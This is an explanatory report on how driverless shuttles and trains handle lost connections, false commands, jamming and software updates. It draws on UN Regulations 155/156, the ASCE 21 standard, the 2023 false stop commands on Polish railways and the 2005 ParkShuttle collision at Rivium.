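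Logging can reveal an attack, though it does not prevent one. The shuttle and the desk should keep separate records that the people they cover cannot edit. If the shuttle recorded a command that no desk sent, the company has good reason to suspect an intruder in the back end. An insider who knows that every release is recorded under their name is also less likely to misuse one.

### Checks on board and the problem of updates

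Only an onboard system that can refuse commands, such as German law requires, can block a dangerous command from someone with the right key and permission. This safeguard does not cover stop commands, which designers tend to make easy to send because stopping seems harmless. Those commands need authentication too, as the false stop commands on Polish railways showed.

A malicious or faulty update is harder to deal with because it can replace the software that does the checking. Part of the check should therefore run on a separate controller that nobody can update by radio. This controller could be simple. For example, it could brake when a laser scanner detects something close ahead, regardless of the main computer's commands.

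Singapore does not update its public buses remotely. Authorised staff install updates by cable at the depot, after the transport authority has checked their purpose. In Canberra, the transport operator also installs its own updates, and nobody has ever switched on the remote function in its Yutong buses, according to the minister Chris Steel.

Updating a large fleet by cable is slow, however. Siow told parliament that remote updates are necessary to close security gaps promptly, and his ministry is studying how to introduce them safely. If an update takes an hour and three technicians work around the clock, a fleet the size of Movia's needs more than eight days. Until a bus is updated, anyone who knows about the gap can use it. Ten shuttles would take about four hours, so updating by cable is the better choice for a small fleet whose staff already inspect every vehicle each morning.

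### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two United Nations regulations set the common standard for vehicle cybersecurity. In *Buses*, the transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that Britain had introduced both in November 2025.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to reduce the threats to a vehicle when designing it, and to watch for new threats and respond to attacks once it is on the road. Continuing this work after the design stage is useful because attackers keep finding new methods. An authority examines the manufacturer's procedures and the vehicle type.

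Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to deliver software updates safely and securely, document them and keep the vehicle's user informed. According to Siow, the two regulations together require updates to be secure, authenticated, traceable and recoverable. In practice, the vehicle must verify that an update is genuine, the manufacturer must know which version each vehicle runs, and an update that fails halfway must not leave the vehicle in a dangerous state.

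According to Pelican, every Yutong vehicle supplied to Europe complies with both regulations. If that includes Ruter's bus, a vehicle can comply even though its manufacturer could stop it remotely. The regulations require the manufacturer to protect its update system from unauthorised access, but they leave the manufacturer in control of it. They also give the user a right to be informed about updates, but not to refuse them.

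The transport company's control room is another gap, because the duties fall on the manufacturer. Someone using a supervisor's stolen password can stop a fleet of fully approved shuttles. The Danish agency referred Movia to other rules that deal with an organisation's own security, including the standard ISO 27001 and the EU's NIS2 directive.

The regulations also leave the choice of methods largely to the manufacturer. They do not specify how long a command stays valid, who must approve an update, or whether a vehicle should stop when it detects a possible attack. A buyer who wants these points settled has to put them in the contract from the start. Movia's contracts can run for up to 14 years, and it cannot require operators to replace their buses before a contract ends.

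National governments have limited freedom to add their own rules. Norway's ministry is still examining what the harmonised European vehicle rules would allow, and says it knows too little so far to judge technical measures. Its proposals of August 2026 therefore deal with purchasing. The ministry advises counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and would allow exceptions from the zero-emission rule where security requires it. It notes that diesel buses from the same suppliers would not help, because the weakness is in the connection, not the electric motor.

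### When stopping is what the attacker wants

A shuttle that stops whenever it suspects an intruder is well protected against hijacking, but an attacker can easily force it to stop. The simplest way to do this is jamming, which means transmitting radio noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. The jammer cannot read or change any message, and encryption does not prevent jamming. Security engineers call this denial of service, because the attacker only prevents others from using the connection.

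Jamming has a limited range, so it is a poor way to stop shuttles all over a town. It also disrupts other people's phones, so the mobile operator is likely to notice. But a shuttle passes the same corner on every lap, so jamming that corner can close the route. A second mobile network helps only if the jamming doesn't cover its frequencies, but the light link tested in Matsue would keep working.

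False alarms can stop the service without any attacker. If *n* shuttles each run *c* security checks a day, and a check gives a false alarm with probability *f*, the company can expect

*N* = *ncf*

false alarms a day. Ten shuttles that each run a check every minute for 16 hours make 9,600 checks. Even if only one check in 100,000 is wrong, there will be about 35 false alarms a year. If a real intrusion happens once in ten years, the staff will deal with about 350 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably learn to dismiss them. If every alarm also stops a shuttle, the alarms will cause far more disruption than the intruders.

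The shuttle should therefore react according to what it has detected.

| What the shuttle detects | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Silence on the link, with no other sign of an attack | Drive on to a suitable stopping place |
| A command with a false signature or an expired time | Discard it, record it and drive on |
| A correctly signed command that would endanger people | Refuse it and alert a second person in the control centre |
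| Altered software, or a failed check of its own systems | Stop as soon as it is safe and wait for staff on site |

The second row is easy to get wrong. If the shuttle stopped when it received a message with a false signature, an outsider could stop it by sending such messages, without stealing a key. German law does not require a stop in this case, because it requires one when someone has gained access, and the sender of a rejected message has not.

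In the first row, driving on carries some risk, because someone jamming the link may want to cut off the supervisor before doing something else. If the shuttle is inside its design domain and its sensors and software are working, that risk is smaller than the risk of stopping in a junction.

The hardest decision is whether to disconnect the servers when the company suspects an intruder in its back end. Disconnecting them would shut the intruder out, but it would also cut off every shuttle. If the shuttles then stop wherever they are, the result will resemble the evening in Wuhan, so whoever is on duty will hesitate to disconnect on suspicion alone. A false alarm will only delay passengers if each shuttle can reach a safe stop and open its doors unaided, and the person on duty can then disconnect the servers within minutes.

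## Driverless trains on their own track: lost signals and false commands

Driverless metros and the people movers between airport terminals have carried passengers without staff on board for decades. They also lose their connection to the control centre, but a stop does far less harm than it would on a street, because nothing else uses their track. The control centre can therefore stop every train at once with little risk of a collision.

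### How a train gets permission to move

In radio-based train control, each train calculates its position from markers on the track and the rotation of its wheels. It reports this position by radio to a computer beside the line, which reserves a stretch of track for the train and sends the train the point where that stretch ends. The on-board computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that point, and brakes if the train goes faster. As the train ahead moves off, the computer beside the line sends new end points farther along the track.

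Control centre staff start and end the service, hold trains at stations and talk to passengers. They don't normally decide whether the track ahead is free.

The train brakes if no valid message arrives before a timer runs out. The timer is needed because the control system sometimes has to withdraw a train's permission to proceed, for example because somebody has fallen from a platform, and a train without a connection would never receive that message. Without the timer, the train would continue to the end of its reserved track, whose location it has stored, and stop only there.

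### 222 metres after the last message

Suppose a train is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, with a timeout *T* of 5 seconds and braking *a* of 1 m/s². After the last message it travels

*s* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 83 + 139 = 222 metres,

which takes almost 22 seconds.

This is safe on reserved track because the control system keeps other trains out of those 222 metres until it has located this one. Nobody can reserve 222 metres of an ordinary street. In 22 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 30 metres, enough to come out of a house and cross the road, so a vehicle on a street has to detect people continuously, whatever its timeout.

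Reserved track also removes the conflict over braking that arises when a shuttle loses contact with its remote driver. Because no car is following closely and nobody should be on the track ahead, the train can brake at 1 m/s², which is gentle enough for most standing passengers.

A five-second timeout also lets the train keep running through short gaps in the signal, such as those during a change of radio cell. But each extra second of timeout adds 17 metres to the track a train needs, and so about a second to the shortest interval between trains. If trains run every 90 seconds, lengthening the timeout from half a second to five reduces the line's capacity by about 5%.

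The system is weakest when a person is on the track. If somebody climbs a fence 150 metres ahead just after the connection fails, the train in the example hits them unless it can detect them itself. Driverless lines therefore depend on fences, platform-edge doors or sensors that detect someone falling onto the track.

### What ASCE 21 requires

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publishes the American standard for people movers, ASCE 21, now in its 2021 edition, *Automated People Mover Standards*. The requirements below come from the draft that ASCE (2017) put to a ballot, so the final wording may differ in places.

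The draft divides the control system into three parts. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits, automatic train operation drives them, and automatic train supervision gives the control centre its displays and commands. Protection takes precedence over the other two.

Signals that matter for protection must be continuous, or repeat often enough for the system to notice an interruption. An interruption must trigger emergency braking early enough to keep the train safe. Like the German rules for shuttles, the draft sets no limit in seconds, but it ties the manufacturer's choice to a calculated stopping distance.

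That calculation must combine the worst conditions, including excess speed, overloading, a downhill slope, slippery track, a tailwind and a partly failed brake. If the train in the example is doing 65 km/h and brakes at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 294 metres to stop instead of 222.

The train behind must also be able to stop in time if the one ahead halts instantly. Many of the drivers in the Braunschweig recordings left far less room than that, which is why a sudden stop is more dangerous on a road. The draft allows closer spacing for networks of small vehicles with fewer than 25 passengers each, subject to an independent safety review. Informed Infrastructure's *Updated ASCE Standard 21 Establishes Acceptable Level of Safety and Performance* lists new spacing rules for such networks among the changes in the final edition.

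The response depends on which part has failed.

| What goes wrong | What the trains do | What automatic running then requires |
|---|---|---|
| A signal needed for protection stops | Emergency braking to a standstill | A reset, once it is safe to move |
| The system loses the trains' positions | Emergency braking to a standstill | The system locates and identifies every train itself |
| A door unlocks while a train is moving | The train brakes to a standstill | Authorised staff reset it on site |
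| The supervision system fails completely | Carry on, unless the operator orders a shutdown | No restart, if the trains kept running |

The last row differs most from the German rules, under which a shuttle that loses contact with its supervisor has to stop. A people mover can keep running because the supervisor's screens are not used to keep trains apart. The draft still requires an alarm when a train fails to respond to the control centre, and emergency controls that can stop all trains and cut their power without the supervision system.

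For people movers with radio-based control, the draft replaces its rules on protection and driving with the IEEE 1474.1 standard. The first three rows therefore apply directly only to people movers with other kinds of control system, but the rules for the control centre apply to all people movers.

### Restarting, and getting people out

If a train loses a protection signal halfway between two airport terminals, the draft requires it to brake to a standstill, and nobody can cancel the braking before the train stops. The control centre must display an alarm within two seconds of the system detecting the fault.

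If the signal returns, the emergency brake has to be reset, either by a person or automatically. The draft leaves the method to a hazard analysis, so a manufacturer may be able to justify a reset from the control centre. The brake stays on while the protection system still detects a problem, even if someone tries to reset it. The only way to override this is to switch the train to full manual control, which disables its protection, and have a member of staff drive it.

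Restarting takes longer if the system no longer knows where the trains are, because it has to detect and identify every train before automatic running resumes. The draft forbids staff to restart automatic running using positions they have entered by hand, so even an operator who is sure that the track is empty has to wait for the system to confirm it.

Meanwhile, the passengers are sitting in a stationary train, perhaps on a viaduct. If one of them forces a door, staff have to go to the train and reset it before it can run automatically again. If people climb out onto the track, the operator has to keep other trains away and cut the power before staff lead anyone along it.

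Passengers don't always wait for that. In July 2014, control system failures stopped Vancouver's driverless metro, SkyTrain, twice in five days, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. The second failure happened because an electrician accidentally cut the power to the control system. Even after the control system was repaired, trains could not safely start moving again while people were on the track.

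### The false stop commands in Poland

In August 2023, false radio commands stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland. The trains had drivers, but the railway used an analogue radio system with an emergency stop function, which brakes a train automatically when its radio receives a certain sequence of tones. The system does not authenticate the command, so anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter can send it.

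The trains behaved as designed. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was delays to passenger and freight traffic. The signalling system kept other trains away from the stationary ones, a protection that a shuttle on a street does not have.

The designers had good reason to make the command simple, because someone who sees a collision coming has no time to enter a password. A missed stop can kill people, while a needless one usually causes a half-hour delay. But the designers assumed that only railway staff would have the equipment, and their reasoning holds only if the command can do nothing except stop a train. A forged permission to proceed would be far more dangerous, so messages that let a train move need much stronger protection.

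Polish police arrested two men within days. The lasting remedy is to replace the analogue radio with GSM-R, a digital railway radio system that Poland had begun to install before the incident. GSM-R checks each radio's identity before admitting it to the network. But because GSM-R is based on second-generation mobile technology, the radio does not check the network's identity, so the system lacks the mutual authentication that a driverless shuttle needs. The changeover also takes years, and any locomotive that still responds to the analogue tones remains vulnerable to the same attack.

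### The ParkShuttle at Rivium

The ParkShuttle near Rotterdam is something between a railway and a road service. Its driverless buses have their own lane, with barriers where other traffic crosses. Since 1999, with long interruptions, they have linked the Kralingse Zoom metro station with the Rivium business park in Capelle aan den IJssel.

Boersma, Mica and colleagues (2018), in *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam (the Netherlands)*, describe the second generation of vehicles. One of the paper's four authors worked for the supplier, 2getthere. Six buses, each carrying up to 24 passengers, ran on a 1.8-kilometre route at up to 32 km/h. They navigated with the help of magnets set in the asphalt every four metres, and two laser scanners at the front detected obstacles.

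The control system divides the lane into sections and lets a bus enter the next section only when that section is free. A bus that loses its connection therefore continues to the end of its current section and stops. Unlike the train in the earlier example, it does not need to brake as soon as a timer runs out.

One operator watched up to six buses, twice as many as a supervisor in Eiheiji, and also sold tickets and kept the buses clean. This was possible because the operator did not have to watch traffic. Even so, staff remained the largest running cost.

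Skaters still got onto the closed lane for its smooth asphalt, and cyclists used the overpass as a shortcut. When a bus detected them, it braked and sounded its horn, and the operator could speak to them over an intercom or go and fetch them. The first generation of buses had also stopped for pigeons and flying newspapers, until 2getthere added a second laser and adjusted the settings.

### How a harmless stop became a collision

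On 6 December 2005, one of the buses lost contact with the control system. It stopped as designed, but on a single-lane overpass, where it blocked traffic in both directions. The operator released the overpass by hand so that another bus could use it. According to Boersma and colleagues, the operator did this twice by mistake, and buses received permission to enter from both ends. Two of them collided, with no passengers on board.

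*Driverless robot buses crash, Part 2* (Arthur, 2005), a blog post written days after the accident, adds that operators had restarted the system remotely and that the buses met head-on. Both accounts rest on a press release from Connexxion, the company that ran the service, so they don't confirm each other. They agree that the lost connection did no harm by itself and that the danger came from someone trying to get the service moving again.

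"Human error" still does not fully explain what happened, because the software accepted two conflicting releases for a single lane. ASCE's later draft addresses the same weakness by banning restarts from positions entered by hand. Connexxion and 2getthere evidently thought the cause went beyond one person's mistake, since they changed the software on the buses and in the control system, improved the radio coverage, and revised the operators' procedures and training.

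The obstacle sensors should have been the last safeguard, but they detected the oncoming bus too late because the overpass curved more sharply than specified. Two buses approaching each other also need twice as much distance to stop as one bus approaching a stationary obstacle. At 32 km/h, braking at 2.4 m/s², they need 33 metres instead of 16, so a sensor that detects a pedestrian in time may detect an oncoming shuttle too late.

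Boersma and colleagues date the return to service to September 2008, almost three years later, and report no further accidents up to 2018. According to a paper published by the MaaS Alliance (2020) and written from the supplier's side, the second generation was running from 2006. The later date seems more likely, because Boersma and colleagues cite an April 2007 newspaper article warning of a looming fiasco.

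### The public road that never came

In 2017, ITS International reported in *Dutch autonomous vehicle to operate without driver* that the ParkShuttle was due to start running on public roads in 2018 with no staff on board. In 2018, Boersma and colleagues described a smaller plan. A third generation of buses would take over the existing route in September 2019 and, from 2020, also drive about 300 metres in mixed traffic to a new stop for the Waterbus, a passenger ferry. The operator would be able to intervene from the control room.

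The old buses left service in 2019, but their six successors did not carry passengers until December 2022, according to the transport news site Pitane Blue. An ordinary shuttle bus kept running alongside them at first. Gemeente Capelle aan den IJssel's *Programma Mobiliteit 2020* (2021) still included the new terminus and the ferry connection in the town's plans.

By July 2026, the ParkShuttle's public-road section had been dropped. Gemeente Capelle aan den IJssel's *Omgevingsplanwijziging Rivium, MER en monitoring MER, actualisatie parkeernormen 2025 en Beeldkwaliteitsplan Rivium* (2026), a proposal to the town council, lists this among the changes to the 2020 plan for the area. The ParkShuttle does not run on the public road "for technical reasons", which the proposal does not explain. The cause could lie in the vehicles, the approval or the street itself, so the change can't be attributed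 to remote operation on this evidence.

The service on the reserved lane carried its millionth passenger on 22 October 2026, according to Barel (2026) in *Van experiment tot vast onderdeel in dagelijks woon-werkverkeer*. The MaaS Alliance paper, however, gives a total of more than 8 million by 2020. The new figure makes sense if the count restarted with the new buses, since that would mean about 1,000 passengers per working day, close to the 1,200 a day that Boersma and colleagues give for the old ones.

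### What a road shuttle can take over

A control centre could give a shuttle permission to drive one section at a time, as at Rivium, and end each section where the shuttle can stop without blocking anyone. If the connection failed, the shuttle would use its own sensors to drive on to that point. The overpass shows how important the choice of end points is. A shuttle should enter a junction, a level crossing or a single-lane stretch only if it has both permission and room to leave it.

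Software can also prevent conflicting releases. If two shuttles meet at single-lane roadworks, the control centre's computer should block the release of one until the other reports that it has left the single lane. If the other has lost its connection, the operator cannot tell from the desk whether it has left and needs evidence from a camera or a person on site.

Under ASCE's draft, a system that withdraws permission by ordering trains approaching a set of points to stop must then wait before moving the points, unless it knows that no train is approaching. The wait must be at least 10% longer than a train needs to cover its worst-case stopping distance. With the 22 seconds in the earlier example, the system would wait about 24 seconds. A shuttle's control centre can do the same by letting an old release expire before it gives the road to another vehicle.

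Rail's separation of supervision from protection is harder for shuttles to copy. A train can keep running without its control centre because the protection system still keeps the track ahead clear. A shuttle that has lost its supervisor has only its own sensors. It may be able to reach the next stop, but it cannot run all day because it will eventually need help getting past an obstacle such as a parked van.

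A control centre for shuttles on public streets cannot track all the traffic, as a system with its own track can. ASCE's draft requires such a system to detect every vehicle on the automated track, including those that staff drive by hand. If ten shuttles share a town's streets with a thousand cars, the control centre has the positions of about 1% of the vehicles and none of the pedestrians. If one shuttle reserved a stretch of road, only the other shuttles would have to keep out of it.

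A town can close part of a route to other traffic, though, and it makes sense to start where a stopped shuttle would do the most harm. This need not be as expensive as a railway. The lane at Rivium, for example, was originally designed as a cycle path.
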